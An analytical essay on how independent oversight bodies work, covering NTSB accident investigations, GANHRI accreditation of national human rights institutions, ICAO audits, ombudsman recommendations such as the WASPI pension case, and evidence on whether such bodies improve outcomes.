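One defence of the system is that the parties have opposing interests and so check each other. When USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 and killed 132 people, Boeing argued that a pilot had probably pushed the wrong rudder pedal. The pilots' union blamed the aircraft. In 1999 the board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely caused the rudder to move in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. Boeing's involvement did not prevent a finding against its product, although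 the investigation took four and a half years. The parties check each other less well when they would all prefer to avoid the same conclusion, such as that a maintenance schedule they had all accepted was too lax. Passengers would object to that schedule, but they have no representatives in the working groups.

### The RAND study

In the late 1990s the NTSB asked RAND, a research organisation, to examine how the board staffed its investigations and whether the party system still worked. *Safety in the Skies* (Cynthia Lebow and colleagues, 1999) found that the system was potentially unreliable in certain complex accidents, because party representatives might be pursuing interests other than preventing a similar crash. A firm that expects to be sued for hundreds of millions of dollars has a strong interest in which explanation the board accepts.

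RAND was just as critical of the board's own resources. Its investigators were overworked and had too little training, its facilities were inadequate, and its managers did not know how much time or money each investigation used. These weaknesses also made the party system riskier, since tired investigators with outdated knowledge are less able to challenge a manufacturer's engineers. RAND advised the board to add independent experts from universities, government laboratories and other places with no stake in the result, but did not recommend abolishing the party system.

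The board acted on some of this advice. It opened a training academy in Virginia in 2003. But in 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the classroom space was unused and that the board still lacked a full system for tracking the cost of its investigations. The party system has changed little. It is still open only to organisations involved in the accident, so an independent expert can take part only if the board brings one in separately.

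### Who should do which work

An in-house laboratory gives investigators the most control. The NTSB's own engineers can read a flight recorder or examine a broken part without asking its maker what the damage means. But the laboratory costs almost as much in a quiet year as in a busy one, and its staff may lack the manufacturer's drawings, software and test equipment.

Outside contractors cost nothing between accidents and can bring rare skills. After TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, the board had researchers at the California Institute of Technology study how vapour in a fuel tank could ignite. But finding and hiring contractors takes time, and in a small industry the best-qualified one may have worked for the manufacturer or hope to. Investigators can find independence even harder to achieve when they also need the company's own product to analyse the evidence, as happened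 with OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face breach.

Much of the risk comes from letting a party both explain how its product should work and judge whether it did. On flight 1282, investigators needed Boeing to explain how its factory recorded the removal of a door plug, but the board's own laboratory could check whether the bolts had been in place by looking for the marks they would have left. A board with a limited budget should spend it first on tests like this, where a party has the most to gain from a wrong answer.

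## Accreditation and peer review

Few outsiders can tell whether an investigating body let a manufacturer's engineer steer its tests, or whether its leaders would dare to criticise a minister. An accreditation grade's value to outsiders depends on what the examiners looked at and whether they had reasons to be lenient.

### How GANHRI grades its members

The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) grades its own members against the Paris Principles. The grading is done by a committee of four A-graded institutions, one each from Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Europe. In March 2025 the committee's members came from South Africa, Honduras, New Zealand and Serbia, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal human rights body set to retain its 'A' global ranking* (2025). The UN human rights office acts as secretariat.

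The committee reviews an A-graded institution every five years. The institution sends its founding law, its latest annual report, details of its staff and budget, and a statement of how it complies with the principles. Campaigning groups can also send evidence. The committee then questions the leaders, but it does not reopen the institution's cases.

GANHRI's *After the session* describes the main outcomes:

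- An A officially means full compliance with the Paris Principles. GANHRI concedes that no institution fully complies, so in practice an A means that the committee found no fault serious enough to stop the institution from acting effectively and independently.
- A B means partial compliance. It usually reflects several faults at once, though GANHRI warns that a B-graded institution may still be effective.
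- A deferral postpones the decision, generally for a year and for no more than two except in unusual cases.
- A downgrade from A to B takes effect only after a year, during which the institution keeps its A and can try to put things right.

The committee can also open a special review between the regular ones and take harsher measures in extreme cases. In autumn 2023, GANHRI (2023) published recommendations to remove the Russian institution's status and to immediately suspend the status of the institution in Niger, where soldiers had seized power in July.

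GANHRI's Bureau, a board of 16 A-graded institutions, has final authority over accreditation. An institution has 28 days to challenge a recommendation, and the challenge fails unless at least one Bureau member supports it in writing within the next 20 days. If four members from at least two regions support it, the Bureau decides the matter at a meeting.

GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 institutions with A status and 27 with B status as of 20 November 2024. The totals were the same in March 2025.

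An A-graded institution may speak in its own name at the UN Human Rights Council and before the committees that monitor human rights treaties. It can also vote and hold office in GANHRI, whereas a B-graded one can only attend meetings, as The New Indian Express' *Understanding deferral of global recognition to India's human rights watchdog* explains. GANHRI's *61st session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) reports that institutions from 20 countries made 43 statements at the Council's session in early 2026. Governments lose nothing directly from a lower grade. Only states vote at the Council, and they do so whatever grade their institution has, although Outlook India's *Why NHRC-India's Accreditation Has Been Deferred By UN-Backed Body* suggested that India's vote might be at risk.

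### India and Mauritius

India's National Human Rights Commission has held an A grade since 1999. The accreditation committee deferred its review in 2016 and restored the grade in 2017 after the commission promised reforms. Amnesty International noted that no institution had previously regained an A on promises alone. The committee deferred the review again in 2023 and 2024, and recommended a downgrade in March 2025.

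One reason was the commission's use of police officers, whom Indian law requires the central government to lend it, to investigate complaints that include alleged abuses by the police. The commission replied that it received only officers with exceptional records, according to GANHRI's *SCA recommendation for India*. That reply addresses doubts about the officers' ability, but not the concern that they will go easy on colleagues or that victims will refuse to talk to them.

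The committee also objected to the way India chooses the commission's members. The prime minister, the home affairs minister, two opposition leaders and two presiding officers of parliament recommend candidates to the President. The commission defended this process by saying that elected people with differing views make the choice, but campaigners complain that it does not advertise vacancies. GANHRI recorded that in March 2025 two of the six seats were empty and only one member was a woman.

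The last group of reasons concerned the commission's conduct. The committee had asked the commission to address all human rights violations and to publish its positions on them. The commission answered that it had taken up cases involving minorities, journalists and human rights defenders. The committee still concluded that the commission had not sufficiently maintained its independence and effectiveness, as The Wire's *India's National Human Rights Commission Faces Historic Downgrade* reported.

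India's commission called the grounds for its recommended downgrade arbitrary and challenged them. According to Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Bureau Must Uphold SCA's Downgrade Recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025), the institutions of Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe backed the challenge, just enough support to bring it before a Bureau meeting. The committee had examined questions about Jordan's own institution two years earlier. The Bureau rejected the challenge in December 2025 and sent the case back to the committee, which postponed its final decision from spring to November 2026. Kenya's commission has since announced that it kept its A status at the November session, according to The Standard's *KNCHR retains top global human rights accreditation ahead of 2027 polls*. No result for India was public by early December 2026. GANHRI releases its reports only after institutions have had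 time to challenge them.

The committee was far gentler with Mauritius. In October 2025 it opened a special review after learning that the President had dismissed five of the six members of the country's commission early, under a constitutional clause that allows such dismissals after a general election. The new chair was reportedly a cabinet minister's brother. The complaint also alleged that a commissioner had been reprimanded for reporting detainees' injuries.

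In April 2026 the committee let the commission keep its A status, for reasons set out in GANHRI's *SCA recommendation for National Human Rights Commission of Mauritius*. The commission had written a code of conduct and sent the attorney general a draft law. The draft would create an independent selection panel, exempt members from the post-election clause, and require a hearing before the Chief Justice ahead of any dismissal. The government had promised in writing to consider the draft. Two of the commission's six investigators were police officers on loan, and the commission undertook to stop using such officers. It also admitted that it could not fully investigate police brutality, which it said was the job of another body.

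A guarantee to consider a bill is weak grounds for a top grade. Until parliament passes the bill, the next government can remove the commission's members after its own election. The committee trusted promises from India in 2017 and was still waiting for the reforms eight years later. It also published no finding on whether the commissioner was reprimanded, although that allegation is the most relevant to whether the commission could report what it saw.

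A grade is supposed to show outsiders how independent an institution is, and a mass dismissal of members affects that independence no matter who ordered it. There is still a reasonable case for leniency, because the Mauritian commission did not dismiss its own members, and a B grade would have removed its speaking rights at the UN when it most needed outside support. GANHRI could let a commission in this position keep those rights while giving it a separate, lower mark for its members' security of tenure.

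### What an A grade shows

About 77% of the graded institutions hold an A, which limits how strongly an A can indicate independence. Suppose an outsider believes that half of the 118 institutions, or 59, are independent of their governments. Even if the committee gave all 59 an A, the other 32 A grades would belong to institutions that are not independent, so an A would raise the chance of independence only from 50% to 65%. A B would be much stronger evidence, since on these assumptions none of the 27 institutions with a B would be independent. An outsider who starts with a higher opinion of NHRIs can trust an A more but learns less from it.

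Qatar's National Human Rights Committee is a disputed example. It holds A status, and GANHRI's *62nd session of the Human Rights Council* records that it spoke at the Council in mid-2026. Critics consider it an arm of the government. One of its chairmen became Qatar's labour minister in 2021, and a later chair, Maryam Al Attiyah, also headed GANHRI. Defenders can point to its work on complaints from migrant workers. The chairman's move into government is a reason to suspect that he had held back criticism, though it is not proof. Accreditors would not find that reason by reading the institution's founding law.

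Peers bring knowledge that other examiners lack. A commissioner from Serbia or Honduras knows from experience how a ministry delays a budget or places a friendly official. In GANHRI's *NHRIs share experiences and insights on accreditation process*, Meg de Ronde, the New Zealander who chaired the committee, called peer review a distinctive strength of the process. But each member also knows that an institution it marks down may judge it in a few years. The Bureau's treatment of India is some evidence that members don't protect each other, because India's chair, V. Ramasubramanian, was himself a Bureau member. Most institutions never reach that stage, though, and outsiders cannot see the downgrades that the committee decided not to recommend.

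A bigger problem is that laws are easier to check than conduct. Anyone can see from the Indian statute that it provides for police investigators. The committee would have to read the file, and perhaps talk to the family, to find out whether those officers suppressed a complaint about a killing. Ramasubramanian has complained that the Paris Principles concentrate on "cosmetic" matters such as formal structures, and has suggested that another body should take over from GANHRI. Ten human rights groups and networks called that suggestion self-serving in Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Members Should Sustain Pressure for Reforms at the Indian Human Rights* (2026). They are right that he has an interest in the matter, but his criticism still has some force. If it is correct, India may have done better in past reviews than its conduct deserved.

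### What governments copied from the Paris Principles

Governments that want the reputation of having an NHRI without the inconvenience can do only what the Paris Principles plainly require. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) found evidence that many did. It recorded which of 22 legal safeguards each of 107 countries gave its institution when founding it. The Principles word eight of these safeguards firmly, meaning precisely and without options or conditions, word another nine flexibly, and omit five.

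Among institutions founded after the 1991 Paris meeting, a safeguard had a 74% chance of adoption if it was firmly worded and a 55% chance if it was omitted. Flexibly worded safeguards were no more likely to be adopted than omitted ones. The gap between firm wording and omission was widest in authoritarian states, where the chances were 81% and 42%, compared with 73% and 60% in democracies.

The choice of firm or flexible wording probably made a difference in itself. Linos and Pegram argue from the way the text came about that the drafters did not use firm wording only for things governments found easy. In a normal treaty negotiation, diplomats spend years softening whatever their governments dislike. In Paris, four people from the institutions of Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines wrote the draft behind the scenes of a three-day workshop, and the participants adopted it on the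 last day without debate. The drafters knew so little about Latin American ombudsmen that they left out or played down many features of that model. Experts whom Linos and Pegram later surveyed rated the firm and flexible safeguards as almost equally hard to introduce, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale.

The study also suggests that flexible wording did harm. In authoritarian states, institutions created before the Paris meeting had a 64% chance of having a given flexibly worded safeguard, compared with only 44% for those created later. This result is less certain because it compares different countries and covers only 30 authoritarian states.

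Some of the neglected safeguards are among the most useful. Linos and Pegram class the Principles' wording on the power to compel evidence as flexible, and they found no mention of protection from dismissal without cause. Yet their experts rated the importance of these two safeguards at 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5. A government could adopt every firmly worded term and still create a commission that cannot obtain police files and whose members it can dismiss without cause.

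Accreditation can repair part of this damage. GANHRI's General Observations interpret the Principles and turn vague or missing terms into specific requirements, including a fair procedure for dismissing members. The committee could therefore press India about police investigators, which the 1991 text does not mention.

### Whether the threat of a downgrade changes laws

Australia is the clearest example of a government that amended its law to protect its human rights commission's A status. In 2022 the committee deferred its review of the Australian Human Rights Commission because ministers had appointed some commissioners without an open, advertised process. Later that year parliament passed an Act requiring such a process, and the government said it wanted to help the commission keep its A status. The commission kept it in October 2023, when the committee acknowledged its efforts to change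 the process, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *NHRIs of Australia and Nepal maintain 'A status' accreditation*. A new government had taken office between the deferral and the Act and might have changed the law anyway, but the deferral gave it a specific fault to correct and a deadline.

South Korea's reform went less far. After three deferrals in 2014 and 2015, it amended its law in 2016 to improve the selection of commissioners and give them immunity for their official work, as its delegation told the UN Human Rights Council. The threat to the commission's A grade prompted the amendment, and the pressure eased once the commission had kept the grade, although the committee again asked for an independent selection body. Five years later, GANHRI's *SCA recommendation for National Human Rights Commission of Korea* (2021) noted that the President, the National Assembly and the Chief Justice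 still had no single procedure for choosing members.

Institutions take the threat of a downgrade seriously. When GANHRI announced a special review of the Korean commission in 2025, the commission assigned 11 people to a team to prevent one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission Forms TF to Prevent Downgrade*. Those people could otherwise have worked on complaints.

In India the threat has so far changed the commission's publicity more than the law. Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026) acknowledges that the commission has opened more cases on its own initiative and improved its public communications. But the commission's redesigned website shows large totals of complaints and closed cases and no longer gives figures for deaths in custody. Domestic critics can at least cite the recommendation. In a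 lecture in December 2026, the Supreme Court judge Ujjal Bhuyan used it to question the commission's effectiveness, as Anand reports in *SC judge Justice Ujjal Bhuyan questions NHRC's inaction during Manipur violence*.

### Aviation audits and ombudsman reviews

ICAO audits states rather than accident boards. Its auditors ask a long list of set questions about eight areas of aviation safety, including accident investigation. They mark each answer satisfactory or not, and ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers as a score for "effective implementation". Accident investigation has long been among the lowest-scoring areas.

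The audit questions first cover the law, such as whether it sets up an independent investigating authority, and then practice, including whether investigators have completed their training and whether the state publishes final reports. During a visit, auditors can ask to see the training records and a sample of reports, but they do not test whether the reports identified the right cause. In a small country with no recent serious accident, they may have little to examine except the manual.

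A country can also score highly and still have a serious weakness. In 2008, South Korea scored almost 99% across all the areas that ICAO examined, when its accident board was part of the transport ministry. This does not mean the auditors made a mistake, since ICAO only later required an independent authority. But anyone relying on the score would have had no warning of the distrust that followed the Jeju Air crash.

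No worldwide system grades ombudsmen. In Britain and Ireland, the Ombudsman Association, a membership body, admits schemes that meet its criteria, which include independence, fairness and openness. Some offices also invite peers to review them. In 2018 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who handles complaints about British government departments and the health service in England, invited a panel led by Peter Tyndall, then Ireland's ombudsman. Such a panel can be frank because a bad verdict carries no formal penalty for the office. But the office decides whether to be reviewed and by whom, so it can avoid a review it expects to go badly or choose reviewers it gets on with.

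| | GANHRI accreditation | ICAO audit | Ombudsman peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who judges** | Four fellow NHRIs | Trained auditors | Colleagues the office invites |
| **Main evidence** | Laws, reports, outside submissions, an interview | Laws, manuals, staff records, sample reports | Whatever the office and panel agree on |
| **Can the body avoid it?** | Only by giving up its grade | No, if the state belongs to ICAO | Yes |
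| **Result of failing** | Loss of speaking and voting rights | A low public score and a plan to correct faults | Advice |

ICAO's audit comes closest to testing real investigations, because its auditors can compare a state's procedures with the reports its investigators produced. GANHRI mostly reviews paperwork, although it gets some information about conduct from outside submissions. An ombudsman review could go further than either if the panel read closed case files, but an office does not have to share them.

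GANHRI could adopt the same check at moderate cost. It reviews about 18 A-graded institutions a year, so reading ten randomly chosen files from each would mean reading about 180 a year. The committee would need translators, paid readers and rules to protect complainants' names. It would also have to choose the files itself from a complete list of cases, because an institution that picked its own samples would send its best work.

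## Whether recommendations are carried out

Even an excellent investigation prevents little harm if nobody acts on its recommendations. Many bodies therefore publish an acceptance rate, the share of their recommendations that recipients agree to or carry out. Some published rates do not separate recommendations that were carried out from those that were only agreed to.

### From recommendation to closure

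After a damaged pipeline leaked crude oil off California in October 2021, the NTSB recommended that the federal pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt safety management systems, which are formal routines for finding and fixing hazards. The regulator published the bulletin in March 2025, and the NTSB lists the recommendation as adopted.

The board has to address each recommendation to someone with the power to act, and its staff try to ask for something they can measure. The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply in writing, stating whether the department will carry out all, part or none of the recommendation and explaining any refusal. Companies have no duty to reply, but the board asks them to do so within the same period. Annex 13 also gives a state 90 days to reply to a recommendation from another state's investigators.

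Staff then compare the reply with the request and draft a classification for the board's members to approve. For an open recommendation, the classification records whether the response is acceptable or unacceptable. The board closes a recommendation when the addressee has finished the work, when later events have made it irrelevant, or when asking again would be pointless. In 2025 the staff reviewed 132 responses, held 62 meetings with addressees and followed up 138 times by email or phone. If the board closes a recommendation to the transport department or the Coast Guard as unacceptable, it must explain why to Congress.

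An EU institution has three months to answer a recommendation from the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies and can report a refusal to the European Parliament. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman asks an organisation for evidence that it has apologised, paid compensation or changed its procedures, and can report a refusal to Parliament.

### What the rates count

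| | Rate | What counts as success | What the rate misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NTSB** | 90% of recommendations closed in 2025 | The addressee did what the board asked, or an acceptable alternative | Refused recommendations that are still open |
| **European Ombudsman** | About 80% in the years around 2020 | A positive reply to a proposed solution, a recommendation or a suggestion | Whether the institution later did what it promised |
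| **UK Parliamentary Ombudsman** | 99%, a figure quoted in Parliament in 2026 | The organisation complied | How much each recommendation mattered |

The NTSB's 90% figure comes from 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 closed as unacceptable. For federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard alone, the figures were 36 and 7, or 84%. But those agencies had another 197 recommendations open with unacceptable responses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, had all five of its closed recommendations rated acceptable, but another 62 were open with unacceptable responses.

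A board could therefore keep its rate high by never closing a refused recommendation, although it may also leave one open because it still hopes to persuade the addressee. Adding the 197 to the year's 43 closures would cut the agencies' rate to 15%, but that would understate their compliance because it compares one year's successes with many years' refusals. A better measure would take all the recommendations a board issued in a given year and count how many the addressees had carried out five and ten years later.

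A recommendation may change little even when it is carried out in full. After a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the NTSB asked the county's emergency agency to update its plans. The new plan recommends that when the agency itself obtains a train's cargo list, it immediately pass the list to the commander at the scene. The NTSB counts this as full implementation, but the agency has no legal power to make fire crews follow the plan.

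The 99% figure for Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman comes from an April 2026 exchange in the Commons, reported in Westminster Brief's *State Pension Age Changes*. The office mostly recommends that one organisation apologise to one person or pay a modest sum, and few organisations find it worth refusing. A rate based on the number of recommendations gives such an apology the same weight as compensation for millions of people.

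This can be misleading. In an invented example, two bodies each make 20 recommendations. One is timid and mostly asks for training reminders and clearer notices, many of which the recipients had already planned. The other is ambitious and asks for new equipment and different working hours.

| | Timid body | Ambitious body |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendations carried out** | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| **Acceptance rate** | 90% | 50% |
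| **Would have happened anyway** | 12 | 2 |
| **Serious injuries each one prevents per year** | 1 | 5 |
| **Injuries prevented because of the body** | 6 × 1 = 6 | 8 × 5 = 40 |

Even if all the changes were new, the ambitious body would do more good if each of its successes prevented more than 1.8 times as much harm as one of the timid body's (18 ÷ 10). But a body may also score 50% because half of its recommendations are impractical, and the only way to find out is to read the recommendations and the replies.

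### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. The helicopter route passed beneath the approach to the jet's runway, and at some points aircraft following the charts could be only about 75 feet apart vertically.

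The collision followed many warnings. NTSB staff searched records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA could have run the same search before the collision.

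According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), the board had also been asking since 2008 for aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, which receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and shows pilots the traffic around them. These aircraft must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their own position, but the FAA never required ADS-B In.

The NTSB (2026) describes a simulation of the accident in which ADS-B In would have given the jet's crew a first spoken warning of the helicopter 59 seconds before the collision and a second 35 seconds before. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position that night, but ground stations can relay radar positions for such aircraft. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, has said the equipment would have prevented the collision. She is probably right, because the crew would have had almost a minute to look for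 the helicopter or change course. However, no simulation can show what they would have done.

The investigation took a year, with a 33-hour public hearing and more than 19,000 pages of published evidence. On 27 January 2026 the board adopted a final report with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. By then the Senate had unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, but in February the bill fell one vote short in the House.

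House committee leaders introduced a rival bill, the ALERT Act, whose stated aim was to address all 50 recommendations. The board publicly disagreed. In a letter of 26 February, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) told the committees that the bill would address only "a few" of the recommendations and that the board could not support it. The bill's biggest omission was a full requirement for ADS-B In. The board also published a comparison of the bill with its own recommendations so anyone could check the complaint.

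Over the next few weeks the committee leaders met the board and rewrote the bill. According to NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the 24 March text would require actions that, "when completed, would address our recommendations". Pilots and bereaved families were also pressing Congress, so the board was not solely responsible for the changes. But it had named specific faults, and within a month the sponsors had corrected them to its satisfaction.

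The House then passed its bill, which left two competing versions and no law. In July, Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps. On 17 November, leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that already carry ADS-B Out. The rules for military aircraft, which matter because the collision involved an army helicopter, were still unsettled, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, expected Congress to pass a final bill by the end of the year.

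The FAA had meanwhile separated helicopters from airliners around the airport and stopped controllers from relying only on pilots to see and avoid each other. NDTV's *US Congress Agrees On Civilian Plane Locator Mandate After 2025 Midair Collision* reports that the families did not accept these steps as a substitute for the equipment. Hamaad Raza, whose wife was on the jet, called the crash a "ticking time bomb". The families have a good argument, because a new route in Washington does not protect crews approaching other airports. Changing the route was also cheaper, and the FAA could do it on its own authority, whereas requiring ADS-B In would cost aircraft owners across the country money and involve the armed forces.

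### Women's state pension age

Britain raised the age at which women receive the state pension from 60 to 65 and then to 66. In March 2024 the Parliamentary Ombudsman (renamed the Public Service Ombudsman in October 2026) reported on how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had told women born in the 1950s about the change. The DWP had started writing to them individually 28 months later than it should have. The Ombudsman found that this delay was maladministration, and that because of it the women who complained had lost opportunities to make informed decisions and felt less in control of their finances.

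The Ombudsman expected the DWP to refuse a remedy and took the unusual step of asking Parliament to provide one. The proposed payment was between £1,000 and £2,950 per woman, according to the campaign group WASPI's *Briefing for MPs* (2026). In December 2024 the government accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay. MoneySavingExpert (2026) reports that one reason was DWP research suggesting that 73% of the women had known about the change by 2004.

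WASPI (Women Against State Pension Inequality) asked the High Court to review the refusal and obtained a hearing for December 2025. In November, the government withdrew its decision. Officials had failed to show the minister a 2007 evaluation of letters the DWP used to send people about their pensions. The government agreed to decide again and paid £180,000 of the campaign's roughly £365,000 in legal costs.

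On 29 January 2026, in its second decision, the government again refused compensation. In *Government response to Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman’s (PHSO) Investigation*, the new minister, McFadden (2026), used the 2007 evaluation to support the refusal. He argued that most of the women would not have read and remembered an earlier letter, and that those who knew least about pensions were the least likely to read one. The Independent's *Waspi women denied compensation for second time* adds that he thought it impractical to set up a scheme to identify the women who had suffered injustice, and put the cost of paying everyone at up to £10.3 billion.

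The government's position is consistent, because an office can be at fault for not sending a letter that would have made no difference. But its own figures suggest that many women might have benefited from the letter. Paying £2,950 each to about 3.5 million women would cost £10.3 billion, and 27% of them, roughly 940,000, would not have known in 2004 about the change. Some will have found out before the letters were due, and others would have thrown the letter away. Even so, an argument about "most women" is a weak reason for paying none of them.

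The department responsible for the mistake was also deciding how much harm the mistake had done, which the independent Ombudsman had spent years investigating. A government may reasonably decide that it has better uses for £10 billion. It could then accept the finding of injustice but refuse to pay because of the cost, without weakening the authority of the Ombudsman's findings in the next case.

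Political support for the women has been wide but weak. In June 2026, 101 MPs signed a motion condemning the refusal. That month Andy Burnham, a senior Labour politician, called for "recompense" but accepted a day later that the decision was final, according to Professional Pensions' *Andy Burnham clarifies stance on Waspi compensation* (2026). He became prime minister that summer. UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026) records that in October a minister in his government answered a question about redress by referring to the January decision.

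WASPI has started a new court case, in which the Ombudsman has filed a defence of her report. In an answer on 20 October, when the case was still under way, the government put its own legal costs at about £120,000 plus tax (UK Parliament, *Women against State Pension Inequality*, 2026).

### Means of pressure

A duty to reply is the mildest form of pressure. It stops an addressee from ignoring a recommendation and makes the addressee give reasons that others can test. The FAA had to answer the board after the Washington collision, and the board could then criticise those answers in public. But a bad answer also satisfies the duty, and the FAA kept refusing recommendations on ADS-B In for more than 17 years.

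Reports to a legislature work best when the legislature can overrule the body that received the recommendations. Congress can order the FAA to do what the board recommended, though agreeing on the wording may take a long time. In Britain the government normally controls a majority in the Commons, so overruling it often requires the votes of its own supporters. A motion like the one on pensions has no legal effect, however many MPs sign it.

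Some of the best evidence on publicity comes from American workplaces. The federal safety regulator used to issue a press release when a fine passed a certain amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared the effects of fines just above and just below that level. After a press release, similar workplaces nearby broke fewer safety rules, and Johnson estimated that one release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. Those employers could avoid bad publicity at moderate cost, but the British government has apparently decided to accept years of bad publicity over pensions because paying would be more costly.

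Courts can force a government to give better reasons for rejecting an ombudsman's findings. WASPI's *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026) cites earlier rulings that ministers need "cogent reasons" to do so. The campaign's first case against the government's refusal also made the government hand over internal documents, and the prospect of a trial helped to undo a decision that Parliament had been unable to change. But the court cannot order compensation. If the campaign wins, the government will have to decide for a third time, and it could refuse again with better arguments.

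One of those earlier rulings suggests that a government willing to act may also be necessary. In 2008 the Ombudsman found that regulators had failed customers of Equitable Life, an insurer that had come close to collapse. The government rejected parts of the report, but the High Court ruled in 2009 that some of the government's reasons for doing so were inadequate, which kept the customers' claim open until the government changed. Large payments came only after the 2010 election, when a new government that had promised to compensate customers set aside about £1.5 billion, far less than their estimated losses.

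### How much of the improvement is due to investigations

Flying has become much safer since governments set up accident boards, but engines, simulators, weather forecasts and collision warnings have improved too. Boards contributed to some of those improvements, but manufacturers and airlines also had their own reasons to make them, since crashes drive customers away.

Accident figures can also improve by chance after an investigation. Suppose an airport averages four near misses a year. If investigators arrive only after a year with nine, the next year will probably be better whatever they recommend. Anyone who compares the two years will credit the investigators with a return to normal.

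Even in a single case, it is hard to tell how much of a change is due to an investigator's recommendations. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the Washington airport two days after the collision. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, nearly six weeks later, and the FAA then made the restrictions permanent. The board can fairly claim credit for that last step, but the FAA had first imposed the restrictions in response to the collision itself.

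Acceptance rates also leave out safety actions, which organisations take without a formal recommendation. After a streetcar derailed in Massachusetts in October 2024, NTSB investigators could not establish why the operator had passed a double red signal, because the vehicle had no cameras. The investigators urged the transit authority to install cameras, and it began doing so in April 2025, according to the NTSB.

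No study seems to have isolated the effect of accident investigations on later accidents. The effect of human rights institutions is also hard to isolate by comparing countries, because governments that create strong institutions differ in other ways too. The nearest good evidence comes from a 2012 study of workplace inspections in California by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. Injuries fell by 9.4% at workplaces that the state's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection, compared with similar workplaces it had not inspected. But inspectors can impose fines and order changes on the spot, so the result is weak evidence about bodies that can only recommend.

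Accident boards could run a similar test. The NTSB's annual report lists rail and pipeline accidents for which it did not complete a legally required investigation. A researcher could compare what happened next at the companies involved with what happened at companies whose accidents it did investigate. The board presumably gives priority to the worst accidents, which would distort the comparison. When it cannot investigate every accident, it would do better to choose at random among those of similar importance. The results would still understate the benefits of investigating, because the board often sends its recommendations to every large railway, not only the one that had the accident.

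## Whether legal design predicts performance

More than a hundred countries now have a human rights institution, under laws that differ a great deal, so researchers have far more to compare than they do with accident boards. Unlike the California regulator's inspections, though, these institutions were not assigned at random. Researchers have asked whether a country's human rights record improves once it has an institution, and whether institutions with stronger laws do better than those with weaker ones.

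### Countries with and without an institution

Cole and Ramirez (2013), in *Conditional Decoupling: Assessing the Impact of National Human Rights Institutions*, followed countries from 1981 to 2004. In the long run, every type of institution improved physical integrity rights, which protect people from torture, unlawful killing and arbitrary imprisonment, but none improved civil and political rights, which include voting, free speech and freedom of assembly.

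The improvement appeared only about five years after an institution opened, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education's account of the research. Before that, recorded abuse seemed to rise. Ramirez compares this to a company's new sexual harassment policy, which at first leads to more complaints because employees feel more able to report what was already happening.

That explanation is plausible, but it makes the later fall harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that police torture 1,000 people a year and outsiders hear of 400 cases. After an institution opens, outsiders hear of 600, although the police torture as many people as before. Five years later, outsiders hear of 450. If 60% of cases still come to light, torture has fallen by a quarter, to 750. But if only 45% come to light because victims have lost faith in the institution, torture has not fallen.

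There may also be an error in the other direction. The political scientist Welch cites Christopher Fariss's argument that the standards behind these ratings have become stricter over time, which would hide some real progress. Models that allow for this do show human rights improving worldwide, but that alone would not establish how much human rights institutions contributed.

The delay also leaves less evidence for a long-term effect. By Welch's count, more countries founded their institution in 1996 than in any other year. The study period ended in 2004, so an institution that opened in 1996 would have contributed only three years of data after its first five. The long-term estimate must therefore depend heavily on older institutions.

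Cole and Ramirez looked more closely at Indonesia and Argentina, where changes in abuse are hard to attribute to an institution. Suharto put generals on Indonesia's commission, yet its members began to identify prisoners the state was holding without a clear charge or trial. According to Stanford's account, abuses had declined overall by 1998, five years after the commission opened, but Suharto also fell from power that year. In Argentina, the police returned to torture and excessive force during the economic troubles of the 1990s, and new reforms came under President Néstor Kirchner after 2003. Abuse there seems to have followed the economy and the government of the day at least as closely as the age of any commission.

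A government may create an institution because its record is terrible and foreign critics are pressing it, or because it is already reforming. Cole and Ramirez tried to account for these reasons across the whole sample, but their models can adjust only for what has been measured, and a government's sincerity is difficult to measure.

Politics may explain the lack of effect on civil and political rights. Nearly every government agrees, at least in public, that torture is wrong, as Ramirez points out, but far fewer agree about free speech. A ruler can also restrain brutal police officers without much risk of losing power, but could lose it by holding a fair election. An institution that can only make recommendations will presumably achieve most on issues where leaders risk little by complying.

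### A puzzle about the torture treaty

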